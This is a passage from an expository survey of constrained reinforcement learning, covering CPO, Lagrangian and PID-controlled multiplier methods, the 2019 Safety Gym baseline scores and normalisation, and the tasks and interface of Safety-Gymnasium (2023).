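That precision makes CPO depend on an accurate estimate of the slack. Suppose the batch happened to contain some episodes with unusually low costs and the true slack was 0.05. CPO would take the same step, the cost would rise by 0.2, and the policy would finish 0.15 over the limit. The line search can't detect the mistake because it uses the same batch. Such errors are hard to avoid with 30 episodes per update. If costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, the average over 30 episodes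 is typically off by about 5.5, more than a fifth of a limit of 25. When raising reward also raises cost, CPO's step usually ends right at the predicted limit, which leaves no margin for error.

CPO's normal update can often bring a policy that is over the limit back to it. If the policy is 0.5 over, the step is about (0.12, −0.99), which lowers the predicted cost to the limit and still gains a little return. If the policy is 1.2 over, the normal update can't reach the limit, because no step inside the circle can lower the cost by more than 1. CPO then takes the recovery step (−0.8, −0.6), which lowers the return by 0.8 and leaves the policy 0.2 over the limit for the next update to correct.

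### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather, before Safety Gym existed. They used three robots: a point mass, which was the simplest, a four-legged "ant", and a simple humanoid that did only Circle. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a large circle but has to stay inside a strip much narrower than the circle. For the point mass, the circle had a radius of 15 and the strip extended 2.5 to either side of the centre. In Gather, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 bombs per episode in Gather to 10 in the harder Circle tasks. Each result is an average over 5 or 10 training runs.

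The main comparison was between CPO and a Lagrangian method with the same trust region and line search, so the two differed in how they set the weight on cost. In all five combinations of robot and task, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The Lagrangian method usually reached the limit eventually but often overshot or overcorrected first. With the Lagrangian method, the ant in Circle stayed roughly within its limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but substantially reduced its return.

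This is good evidence that recomputing the weight helps, though CPO also had a safety margin in all but one task. A separate network predicted how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state within the next 5 to 20 steps, and Achiam and colleagues added that probability to the cost. The Lagrangian baseline had the same margin. Without it, CPO came close to the limit but less reliably. The tasks were also simpler than Safety Gym's in some ways. For example, the point mass had episodes of at most 65 steps, compared with 1,000 in Safety Gym. When Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, ran CPO on Safety Gym in 2019 without the predictor, it exceeded the limit on nearly every task, which they attributed to approximation errors.

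### PID control of the multiplier

After that result, Achiam went back to the Lagrangian method with Stooke and Abbeel and tried to fix its oscillation. They treated training as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The cost is the temperature, the limit is the thermostat setting and λ is the heater. Seen this way, the usual multiplier update is integral control, in which the correction depends on the sum of all past errors. Engineers normally add two more terms, and the combination is known as proportional-integral-derivative, or PID, control:

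**λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)**

- The **integral** term, I, is the running sum of cost minus limit, which is not allowed to go below zero. It removes any violation that persists, and with K_P and K_D at zero it gives back the ordinary Lagrangian method.
- The **proportional** term, Δ, is the current cost minus the limit. It reacts to a violation at once and lets go as soon as the violation ends.
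- The **derivative** term, ∂, is the increase in cost since an earlier update, or zero if the cost has fallen. It can raise the penalty while the cost is still under the limit but climbing.

If K_I and K_P are both 0.035, the integral and proportional terms are each 1.225 after the earlier batch with a cost of 60, so λ is 2.45. After the next batch, with a cost of 10, the integral term is 0.7 and the proportional term is −0.525, so λ drops to 0.175. Integral control alone would have left it at 0.7. If the cost rises from 5 to 20, a derivative term with K_D also at 0.035 adds 0.525 to the penalty before the cost exceeds the limit.

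In the spring equation, the proportional term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the friction matrix, where β is the strength of the term. This can only increase friction. The derivative term has a more complicated effect, and Stooke and colleagues note that it may cause instability. Because batch averages are noisy, they smoothed both terms over many updates and measured the rise in cost across 15 updates instead of one.

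### PID on Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues built their controller into PPO and ran it on four tasks, with cost limits of 25 for PointGoal1, 50 for CarButton1 and DoggoGoal2, and up to 200 for DoggoButton1. They varied K_I over several powers of ten with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs for each setting. They measured safety during training by summing the cost above the limit over all updates.

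The ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated or overshot in most environments. On DoggoButton1, with the learning rate K_I at 0.01, its cost oscillated around all four limits tested, and adding proportional control with K_P set to 1 damped the oscillations each time. In all four tasks, proportional control reduced the total cost above the limit whenever K_I was below 0.1, so the learning rate doesn't have to be tuned as precisely. On DoggoGoal2, proportional control also reached combinations of high return and low excess cost that the ordinary method didn't reach at any K_I.

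A fast integral controller could suppress the oscillation by itself, but it reduced return. At K_I = 0.1 on DoggoButton1, λ swung between values at which the agent optimized only reward and values at which it optimized only cost. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term, λ held fairly steady and the agent could keep learning the task at every update. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the same task. In another test, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit on PointGoal1 from 10 to 35 partway through training, and derivative control made the cost rise to the new limit more gradually, which would give an operator watching a real machine more time to step in.

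Every Lagrangian method is sensitive to the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the right λ is ten times larger and the old settings no longer work. One remedy is to rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient at every update. With this change, PointGoal1 runs with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 learned in almost the same way.

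Stooke and colleagues called their results a new state of the art on Safety Gym, but their policy network was larger than those of the 2019 baselines and had a memory, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the controller. The comparison with their own Lagrangian baseline is fairer, because that baseline used the same network and differed only in the controller gains.

Later results for PID are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, both had an average return of 2.91, with average costs of 13.7 for PID and 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Spoor and colleagues compared PID with the ordinary update over ten runs per setting and found that neither was consistently better. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the ordinary update finished with a cost of 9 and a return of 7, while PID finished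 with a cost of 27, far over the limit, and a return of 22. On PointPush1 with a limit of 25, PID had a lower cost (20 against 25) and a higher return (5.5 against 4.4).

But Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Their K_P was at least hundreds of times smaller than the values Stooke and colleagues had used. A cost 35 over the limit would add only 0.0035 to λ through the proportional term, so the experiment provides little evidence about what strong proportional control can do. It does show that PID needs tuning too. *LOCU* (2026) found the same with several cost limits at once, where only a narrow range of gains kept the costs close to their limits.

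### What the proofs assume

Spoor and colleagues cite two proofs that support the Lagrangian method, at least in theory. In 2019, Paternain and others proved that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap, meaning that choosing λ first and the policy second gives the same best value as the original problem. The room example has this property if the agent may mix policies. At λ = 1/3, L is about 18.3 for both the straight policy and the detour, and the best mixture has the same return. In 2005, Borkar proved that λ converges to its optimal value, provided the policy learns on a much faster timescale than λ does.

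Training with neural networks doesn't meet these conditions. The policy gets one modest update per batch, so it is never close to the best response to the current λ. The convergence argument in *PPO-EAL* (2026), a recent variant of PPO-Lagrangian, requires the multiplier's step size to shrink toward zero relative to the policy's, but SafePO lists a fixed rate for the multiplier. Gradient steps can also get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. Even where the proofs apply, they describe the end of training. Stooke and colleagues point out that a multiplier slow enough to meet their conditions would first allow a long series of unsafe policies.

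PID control has less theory behind it. The extra terms vanish once the cost settles at the limit, so they don't change which solutions the method can converge to. Platt and Barr proved that the spring equation converges if the friction matrix A is positive definite, which roughly means there is friction in every direction. For a neural network, whose objective curves up in some directions and down in others, nothing ensures that A is positive definite. The proportional term helps only in the direction that changes the cost. Stooke and colleagues left a more rigorous analysis to future work.

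CPO is the only one of these methods with a guarantee about each update. If the current policy is within the trust region's reach of a feasible one and CPO solves its problem exactly, the new policy's discounted cost is at most

**d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²**,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in either direction, that the new policy has in any state. With the values from the 2017 experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the second part comes to about 5,600 times ε. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 on every step forever has a discounted cost of only 200. So unless ε is below about 0.035, the bound permits more cost than the robot could possibly incur.

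Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that provably never breaks the limit if the first policy is feasible, but its steps would be too small to be practical. The version of CPO that people run also replaces the exact solution with linear predictions, an approximate inverse of H and averages from a finite batch. The 2017 results suggest that these approximations can be good enough on simple tasks, but the proof does not cover them.

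## The 2019 baseline experiment: what the five algorithms scored

When OpenAI released Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues published scores for five algorithms as baselines for later researchers. PPO and TRPO ran unmodified, with no information about cost, to check that doing the task well doesn't automatically make a robot safe. The other three, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, had to keep the average episodic cost at or below 25 in every task.

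### 270 training runs

Each of the five algorithms trained on all 18 constrained tasks, three times per task with different random seeds, for a total of 270 runs. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the network's initial weights. Each run lasted 10 million steps with Point or Car and 100 million with Doggo, which has to learn to walk. Given the batch sizes, a Point or Car agent went through the training loop about 330 times and a Doggo agent about 1,700 times.

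All the policy and value networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. Ray and colleagues tuned the other settings by hand for each class of algorithm until it performed reasonably, and cautioned that the results do not show the best each class could do.

Ray and colleagues called the full set of 18 environments SG18. Training an algorithm once on all of them takes 720 million steps, five sixths of which are for the Doggo robot. For researchers with less computing power, they recommended a set of six called SG6: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. It needs 150 million steps and includes every robot, task and level at least once.

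SG6 is easier than SG18, since four of its six tasks use Point and five are at level 1. TRPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.565 on SG6 and 0.331 on SG18, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. SG6 scores therefore can't be compared directly with SG18 scores.

### Scores relative to PPO

Ray and colleagues measured the return and episodic cost of the final policy, and the cost rate over the whole of training. Raw returns and costs differ too much between tasks to average, so they divided each by the result of their own unconstrained PPO on the same task:

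- **normalised return** = return / PPO's return
- **normalised violation** = max(0, cost − 25) / (PPO's cost − 25)
- **normalised cost rate** = cost rate / PPO's cost rate

To reduce noise, they averaged PPO's return and cost over the last five rounds of training.

Suppose PPO finishes with a return of 20 and a cost of 60, and another agent with a return of 8 and a cost of 32. The other agent's normalised return is 8/20 = 0.4. PPO is 35 over the cost limit of 25 and the other agent is 7 over, so the other agent's normalised violation is 7/35 = 0.2. Any cost of 25 or less gives a violation of zero, so an algorithm can't offset a violation on one task by staying further below the limit on another.

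The same excess can produce very different scores. If PPO's cost were 200 instead of 60, the agent with a cost of 32 would score 7/175 = 0.04.

Ray and colleagues rank any agent that meets the cost limit above any agent that exceeds it, whatever their returns. Between two agents that meet the limit after equal amounts of training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, the rule leaves them unranked. The same rule applies to averages over many tasks, except that the average violation may be slightly above zero if noise could explain it.

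The first part of this rule is still in use. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks which methods meet the limit of 25 on Safety-Gymnasium and then compares the rewards of those that do.

### The case for cost rate

Ray and colleagues expected some disagreement about using cost rate to measure safety during training. They mainly argued that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. They also preferred it to total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although a bad start has little effect on the rate of a very long run. Cost rate is also easy to relate to the limit, since with episodes of 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode had a cost of 25 or less.

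Ray and colleagues counted every unsafe step, not only the cost above the limit, because they reasoned that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. This fits awkwardly with their argument, in the same paper, for preferring constraints to a trade-off between several objectives. There they point out that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, below which further reductions no longer make a system usefully safer. If a cost of 25 is that point, an agent with a cost of 5 should not rank above one with a cost of 24 for being safer, but under their rule it can.

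Cost rate can't detect instability, as they admitted. A run in which every episode costs 50 for half of training and 0 for the other half has the same cost rate as one in which every episode costs 25. Later papers use measures that distinguish these runs. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes over the limit and the average excess in those episodes. With a limit of 25, these would be 50 percent and 25 for the unstable run, and both would be zero for the steady one. Tomilin and colleagues average the excess over all of training and divide it by the limit, which gives 0.5 for the unstable run and 0 for the steady one.

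None of these measures shows how the unsafe steps are spread within an episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that a limit on expected cost treats rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones. They propose measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, so that a robot that stays in a hazard for 20 steps scores worse than one that enters 20 hazards for one step each.

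### Averages over the 18 tasks

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The unconstrained algorithms had the highest returns and exceeded the cost limit by the most, so reward and safety conflict in these tasks. The two Lagrangian methods had about 98 percent less excess cost than PPO, but only a quarter to a third of its return. CPO had 78 percent of PPO's return and 59 percent of its excess cost.

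Both Lagrangian methods beat CPO under the ranking rule if we treat their violations of 0.026 and 0.018 as zero. That seems reasonable, because even a policy that fluctuated around the cost limit of 25 would score slightly above zero, since measurements below the limit don't offset those above it. But one or two runs could still have failed seriously. Each average covers 54 runs, so PPO-Lagrangian would also score 0.026 if 53 runs met the limit and one exceeded it by 1.4 times as much as PPO did.

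The rule does not choose between the two Lagrangian methods, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate.

Some loss of return was unavoidable, since PPO earns part of its reward by driving through hazards. It is hard to say how much, because each agent's score is relative to an unsafe agent's, and nobody knew the best safe policy. In the PointGoal1 example, though, a careful driver reached 14 goals and a direct driver reached 15. The Lagrangian agents lost two thirds or more of the return, which suggests that they met the limit largely by giving up on the task. Ray and colleagues concluded that Safety Gym needed stronger or better-tuned algorithms, and OpenAI called the results preliminary.

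### Crowded arenas and a robot that has to walk

The averages by level and by robot show where the Lagrangian methods gave up. Each cell gives the normalised return, then the normalised violation.

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.354 / 0.034 | 0.509 / 0.024 | 0.946 / 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 / 0.019 | 0.153 / 0.013 | 0.621 / 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 1.005 / 0.353 |
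| Car | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.794 / 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 / 0.021 | 0.054 / 0.019 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

TRPO-Lagrangian earned about half of PPO's return at level 1 but only 15 percent at level 2, where the arenas are more crowded. PPO-Lagrangian's share fell from 35 to 13 percent.

CPO probably didn't improve at level 2, even though its violation score was also lower there. PPO's cost is much higher in the crowded arenas, so the same score represents a larger excess. If PPO's cost were 60 on a level 1 task and 200 on the level 2 version, CPO would be about 26 over the limit on the first, with a score of 0.757, and 75 over on the second, with a score of 0.428.

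The algorithms failed when they had to learn walking and safety together. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average return was zero to the precision reported, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk and earned high returns. Constrained learning worked to some extent for Point, which doesn't have to learn to walk.

Ray and colleagues did not test why. One plausible reason is that a robot that can't walk yet gets almost no reward for moving but already runs into things. As the penalty grows, it may therefore learn to stay still before it learns that walking brings reward.

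CPO got Doggo to move toward its goals, with about half of PPO's return, but it exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than PPO, which was trained without the constraint. CPO is built on TRPO, which scored 0.688 for return and 1.513 for violation on these tasks, so the constraint reduced the cost, but by far too little to meet the limit. None of the algorithms learned to make Doggo walk while keeping the cost within the limit.

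Doggo also strongly affects the 18-task averages. On Point and Car alone, the average returns were 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.47 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and CPO's violation was 0.36, compared with 0.593 across all 18 tasks. Ray and colleagues wrote that Lagrangian methods could make progress on several of the Point tasks or even solve them. OpenAI thought the hardest tasks might be beyond the techniques of the time.

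### Why CPO did worse than in 2017

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held costs near the limit throughout training, while a Lagrangian method often overshot it. The 2019 paper, which Achiam also co-authored, reported the reverse. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO" and that this overturned an earlier result.

Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that Safety Gym's tasks were harder than those in the 2017 tests. Achiam suggested a more specific cause in a doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). CPO had kept its predicted cost within the limit in the Safety Gym runs, so Achiam suspected that the prediction was wrong.

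The Lagrangian methods also use approximations, yet they mostly met the limit, probably because they respond to measured cost. If CPO's predicted cost is 10 too low at every update, its updates target a cost of 25 but produce 35 each time. A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above 25, so a constant error like this can't last.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that poor compliance in Safety Gym and similar suites is caused by a mismatch in how costs are added up. CPO predicts changes in cost with a formula for endless episodes in which later costs count for less, but Safety Gym's limit applies to the plain sum over 1,000 steps. In a simple test problem, they found that the formula's error could be larger than the change it was predicting. Their explanation can't fully account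 for the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods, because they find the same estimates in both.

The two experiments differed in more than the difficulty of their tasks. Ray and colleagues used much larger networks than in 2017, when the hidden layers had 64 and 32 units, and they left out CPO's safety margin. Achiam and colleagues had found that this margin almost completely compensated for CPO's approximation errors on their tasks. So the 2019 result shows that plain CPO fails on Safety Gym, but not how CPO would have done with the margin.

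*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reproduced the failure in a comparison of CPO with both Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym and Circle tasks, using the same networks for all three. CPO had the highest return on PointGoal and PointCircle, but it exceeded the limit in all four tasks for which the paper reports on compliance. The paper also attributes the failure to approximation errors, but it cites Ray and colleagues for this explanation and adds no new evidence for it.

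Lagrangian methods are not always reliable either. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both significantly exceeded the limit on Ant-v3, a four-legged robot task that is not part of Safety Gym.

### Seeds, tuning and the choice of PPO

Ray and colleagues ran only three seeds per task and gave no margins of error for the averages, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods. In every group of tasks they reported, CPO's average violation was at least 0.35 and neither Lagrangian method's was above 0.06.

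TRPO-Lagrangian's lead over PPO-Lagrangian is less certain. About four fifths of it comes from the Point tasks, and on the Car tasks the two algorithms had nearly the same return. By comparison, Tomilin and colleagues' 2026 experiments average over 10 seeds.

Tuning is a bigger concern, because Ray and colleagues did not give every algorithm a fixed tuning budget, and one may have benefited from more effort or luckier guesses than another. Stooke and colleagues found that the return depends on the multiplier's learning rate, which makes the Lagrangian scores particularly sensitive to tuning. An average return of 0.24 could therefore partly reflect the settings.

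Achiam's thesis describes how much this can matter in research on rewards for exploring unfamiliar situations, a neighbouring field. Several new methods had each appeared to improve on the last, but a 2019 comparison on more equal terms suggested that many of the gains were illusory or had other causes. Achiam speculated that further progress there would come more from better tuning than from new concepts.

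Dividing each algorithm's return by PPO's return on the same task changes how much each task counts in the average, but not the order of algorithms on any single task. If PPO's return is 2 on one task and 20 on another, one extra point of return adds 0.5 to the score on the first and 0.05 on the second, so tasks on which this particular PPO did badly count for more. Ray and colleagues used a version that stops an update early when the policy has changed too much, instead of the other safeguards common in PPO code. Another version could have given the tasks different weights. Other researchers can easily normalise their results the same way, because OpenAI's README (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software) links to PPO's reference scores and a function that does the normalising.

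PPO also wasn't always the strongest unconstrained algorithm. With the Point robot, TRPO's average return was 1.436. CPO's return of 1.005 was about the same as PPO's but 30 percent lower than TRPO's, so comparing it only with PPO hides that gap. TRPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.565 was 39 percent of TRPO's, and PPO-Lagrangian's 0.348 was 35 percent of PPO's, so most of the difference between the two Lagrangian methods probably comes from TRPO being better at the tasks.

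### A robot that never moves

A robot that stood still throughout training would have a return of about zero and almost no cost, apart from occasional collisions with gremlins. The ranking rule would place it above CPO, PPO and TRPO, which all exceed the cost limit. Neither Lagrangian method would beat it on the 18-task averages, because its cost rate would be lower than theirs. On the Doggo tasks, it would beat PPO-Lagrangian by matching its return of 0.0 with a far lower cost rate.

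The violation score therefore means little without the return. Ray and colleagues set a standard for future algorithms that requires both a higher return and a lower cost rate, with a final policy that satisfies the limit. An agent that stands still can't meet it. They doubted that algorithms like the five they had tested could reduce the cost rate much. Such algorithms discard each batch of experience after using it, so they have to keep running into hazards to keep learning about them. They suggested trying agents that store past experience or learn a model of their environment.

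## Safety-Gymnasium in 2023: the rebuilt suite and its new tasks

By 2023 Safety Gym was cumbersome to install. It called its physics simulator, MuJoCo, through the Python package mujoco-py, and needed a version from October 2019. The package worked only with certain versions of the GCC compiler. OpenAI's *Issues* page for the suite lists failed mujoco-py builds from December 2019 and December 2021. Once mujoco-py's developers stopped supporting it, nobody was likely to fix such faults.

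Ji and colleagues removed mujoco-py and connected their suite to MuJoCo directly. Safety-Gymnasium installs with a single command and can use newer features of the simulator. It also renders images about twice as fast on a CPU, which helps researchers who train on servers without a screen.

### Cost as a separate output

A learning program controls an environment mainly through a function called step. The program passes in an action, and the function advances the simulation and returns the results. In Safety Gym, step returned the cost inside a dictionary of extra information, which ordinary learning algorithms ignore. In Safety-Gymnasium, as the project's README by Ji and colleagues explains, it returns six values:

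- the next observation
- the reward
- the cost
- "terminated", which is true if the task itself has ended
- "truncated", which is true if time has run out
- the dictionary of extra information

Safety-Gymnasium's step function returns a cost alongside the values defined by Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym and a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. Those values include separate signals for termination and truncation, which fixes a problem in Safety Gym. Safety Gym reported a Goal episode as finished when it reached the 1,000-step limit, whereas Safety-Gymnasium reports it as truncated.

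Software for ordinary Gymnasium is written to receive five values and would fail if it received six. Ji and colleagues supply a converter that moves the cost back into the dictionary, and another that takes it back out. A researcher can convert an environment to the ordinary form, apply any standard Gymnasium tool, such as one that rescales observations, and convert it back.

### Why old and new scores don't match

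Ji and colleagues kept the Goal, Button and Push tasks but adjusted the model parameters of the Point and Car robots, which had oscillated excessively in the original suite. They also fixed the ray-tracing version of lidar, which had failed to detect low-lying objects.

Ji and colleagues also objected to Safety Gym's rule that an unsafe step has a cost of 1, however many unsafe events it contains and however serious they are. They argued that this discards information, because knocking a vase away at high speed should have a higher cost than nudging it, and hitting two kinds of obstacle at once should have a higher cost than hitting one. If a robot touches a vase while inside a hazard for 15 steps, its total cost is 15 if each step is capped at 1 and 30 if the two costs are added. With a cost limit of 25, this behavior counts as safe only under the cap.

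Returns and costs from Safety Gym are not directly comparable with those from Safety-Gymnasium, even when the tasks have the same name. An agent might score higher on the new PointGoal1 because the robot is easier to steer. Comparing two algorithms fairly requires running both on the same version of the suite.

Normalizing the scores does not solve the problem, because the two teams normalized differently. Ray and colleagues divided an agent's cost above the limit by PPO's cost above the limit, so an agent exactly at the limit scored 0. Ji and colleagues divided the agent's full cost by the limit, so the same agent would score 1.

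### Racecar, Ant and Circle

Safety-Gymnasium adds two robots to Point, Car and Doggo. Racecar is modelled on the MIT Racecar, a small research vehicle. One of its two controls sets a target speed for the rear wheels, and the other sets the angle of the front wheels, up to 45 degrees either way. Unlike Point, which can rotate on the spot, Racecar has to be moving to turn, so it needs to start avoiding obstacles earlier or back away from them.

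Ant has four legs with two joints each, and the agent sets the torque on all eight joints at every step. Ant is somewhat simpler than Doggo, which has twelve controls, but the agent still has to learn to walk before it can reach anything.

The new navigation task, Circle, is similar to the one in the 2017 CPO experiments, with walls to mark the edges of the strip in which the robot has to stay as it runs around the circle. Write x and y for the robot's position relative to the centre, vₓ and v_y for its velocity, and r for the radius of the circle. The reward at each step is

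**(x·v_y − y·vₓ) / (1 + |√(x² + y²) − r|)**.

The numerator is largest when the robot moves fast, anticlockwise and far from the centre. The denominator grows as the robot strays inward or outward from the circle. With two walls, the cost is 1 when the robot is beyond either wall and 0 otherwise. A version with four walls restricts the robot along both axes. The robot can pass through the walls, which only mark where the cost begins.

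Suppose the circle has a radius of 1.5 metres, the two walls are 1 metre either side of the centre and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. A robot that stays on the circle earns a reward of 1.5 per step, but about 54 percent of the circle lies outside the walls, so it incurs a total cost of about 535 over a 1,000-step episode. A robot that follows the circle between the walls and moves straight along each wall incurs no cost. At the midpoint of a wall, it is half a metre inside the circle, so its reward for that step falls to 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

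A careful agent in PointGoal1 loses very little reward by going around a hazard. In Circle, the safe route at its worst point yields less than half as much reward as the unsafe one, and the agent cannot recover all of the difference however well it drives. Circle's walls also stay in the same place, so an agent can learn one good route and repeat it.

The navigation set combines five robots, four tasks and three levels into 60 environments, 40 of which have a cost. Safety Gym had 27 environments, 18 of them with a cost. Ji and colleagues also describe a task called Run, in which the robot crosses to the opposite side of the map, but the README's table of supported environments does not include it.

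### Six bodies with a speed limit

Researchers had already been testing constrained algorithms on running robots with speed limits, but no official library offered such tasks, and each team had to construct the cost itself. Safety-Gymnasium includes them as its velocity tasks, which use six bodies from Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks and give the agent more reward for moving faster.

The main text of the 2023 paper describes the cost as the Euclidean norm of the velocity, which would make it the speed itself. The paper's appendix gives a different rule, and so does the documentation page Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*:

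**cost = 1 if speed > speed limit, and 0 otherwise**.

The second version, the yes-or-no rule, must be the right one. If the cost were the speed itself, a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps would allow an average speed of only 0.025, and the robot would barely move. The published results also fit the yes-or-no rule, since unconstrained PPO's average costs on these tasks reach 960 but never exceed 1,000, the number of steps in a full episode.

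For bodies that can move only forward and backward, the speed is the absolute value of the forward velocity. For those that can also move sideways, it is √(vₓ² + v_y²). Swimmer is an exception. Its limit applies only to forward velocity, because it moves by swinging from side to side, and the swinging would otherwise count as speeding.

To set the limits, Ji and colleagues trained unconstrained PPO on each body and took half of the highest speed it reached. The tasks are now in their second version, with different limits from the first:

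| Body | Shape | Current limit (v1) | First limit (v0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg | 0.7402 | 0.37315 |
| Walker2d | Two legs, moves in a vertical plane | 2.3415 | 1.7075 |
| HalfCheetah | Flat runner with a front and a back leg | 3.2096 | 2.8795 |
| Ant | Four legs | 2.6222 | 2.5745 |
| Humanoid | Two arms and two legs | 1.4149 | 2.3475 |
| Swimmer | Chain of links in a fluid | 0.2282 | 0.04845 |

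Between the first version and the second, the speed limit rose almost fivefold for Swimmer and fell by 40 percent for Humanoid. A Humanoid running steadily at a speed of 2 would have a cost of zero in the first version but break the limit at every step in the second, so papers need to state which version they used.

These limits depend on how fast one algorithm learned to run, and therefore on how long it trained, rather than on what is dangerous for the robot. One edition of the documentation gives 1 million training steps, while Safety-Gymnasium's newer edition gives 10 million. PPO can also exceed the reference speed in other runs. In the 2023 experiments, its average return on HalfCheetah was about 7,014. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so the average speed must have been above 7, more than twice the limit of 3.21.

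The cost doesn't depend on how far the robot exceeds the speed limit. A HalfCheetah running at 3.3 incurs the same cost per step as one running at 7. With the usual cost limit of 25, the robot may exceed its speed limit by any amount on 25 of 1,000 steps.

### A speed limit compared with a room of obstacles

In a velocity task, the agent needs only information about its own body. It has no lidar and nothing to avoid, and its observations include how fast its parts are moving. It has to learn the speed limit from the cost, but the limit is the same at every step and in every episode. The best safe behaviour is simply to run just under the limit, though this may be hard to learn.

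In a navigation task such as Goal, every episode has a new random layout, so the agent has to detect hazards and choose a route around them in an arrangement it has never seen. The same policy can have very different costs in two episodes, because one layout may have a clear path to the goal and another may have three hazards in the way. The average cost in a batch is therefore a noisy signal for updating a penalty. Ji and colleagues link the greater randomness of the navigation tasks to larger swings in the algorithms' performance.

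Velocity and navigation tasks also differ in how reward and cost are related. In a velocity task, both depend on speed, so exceeding the limit always brings more reward and incurs cost. In a navigation task, reward depends on progress toward the goal and cost depends on where the robot is along the way, so a better policy can often improve one without worsening the other.

Agents also incur cost at different stages of training in navigation and velocity tasks. An untrained Point drives through hazards in its first episodes, but an untrained Humanoid can't run fast enough to break its speed limit for long, so much of the cost in a velocity task comes only after the agent has learned to run well. The ant in the 2017 Circle experiment followed a similar pattern.

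Good performance on velocity tasks shows that an algorithm can keep one measured quantity below a threshold. That is useful for a machine with a rated top speed, but it's weak evidence that the algorithm can keep a robot away from obstacles. Averaging results across both kinds of task can hide a difference in performance between them.

### Cameras in place of lidar

Safety Gym could supply a camera image, but its scenes consisted of plain geometric shapes. Safety-Gymnasium adds more realistic scenes and provides images in colour (RGB) or in colour with the distance to each point (RGB-D). Researchers can also request camera input for the older tasks by adding "Vision" to the environment name, as Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* shows for Circle.

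The 2023 paper describes five vision tasks, each with three levels.

| Task | What the robot does | What it has to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| BuildingButton | Operates machines on a construction site | Other robots and obstacles, with more of them at level 2 |
| BuildingGoal | Docks at marked positions on the site | Hazardous areas, and exhaust fans at level 2 |
| BuildingPush | Moves a box across the site | Restricted areas, and fuel drums at level 2 |
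| Race | Drives along a road to a goal | Grass and roadside objects, with a more distant start at level 2 |
| FormulaOne | Drives around a track from one of seven random checkpoints | Barriers and fences, with denser barriers at level 2 |

The README lists two more, FadingEasy and FadingHard, whose names suggest objects that fade from view.

The Building tasks have the same goals as Button, Goal and Push, but the agent sees through a camera, which makes them considerably harder. Unlike the standard lidar, a camera shows only what is in front of it, and a fuel drum can hide the goal. The agent has to learn which patterns of pixels mean danger, and may have to remember a hazard that is no longer in view.

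Ji and colleagues published no algorithm scores for the vision tasks in 2023, when the README still described them as being validated. Their experiments covered 54 environments: 40 navigation tasks, 6 velocity tasks and 8 multi-agent velocity tasks. Later work on agents that learn a model of their environment reported results from image inputs.

### Several agents and the constrained Markov game

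When several agents act at once, the constrained Markov decision process becomes a constrained Markov game. Each agent i chooses an action using its own policy, and the agents' actions together form a joint action that determines what happens next. All agents receive the same reward, which depends on the joint action. Each agent also has its own limit dᵢ and its own cost, which depends on the state and that agent's action.

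With π for all the policies together, J(π) for the expected total of the shared reward and Cᵢ(π) for the expected total of agent i's cost, the problem is to

**maximise J(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i**.

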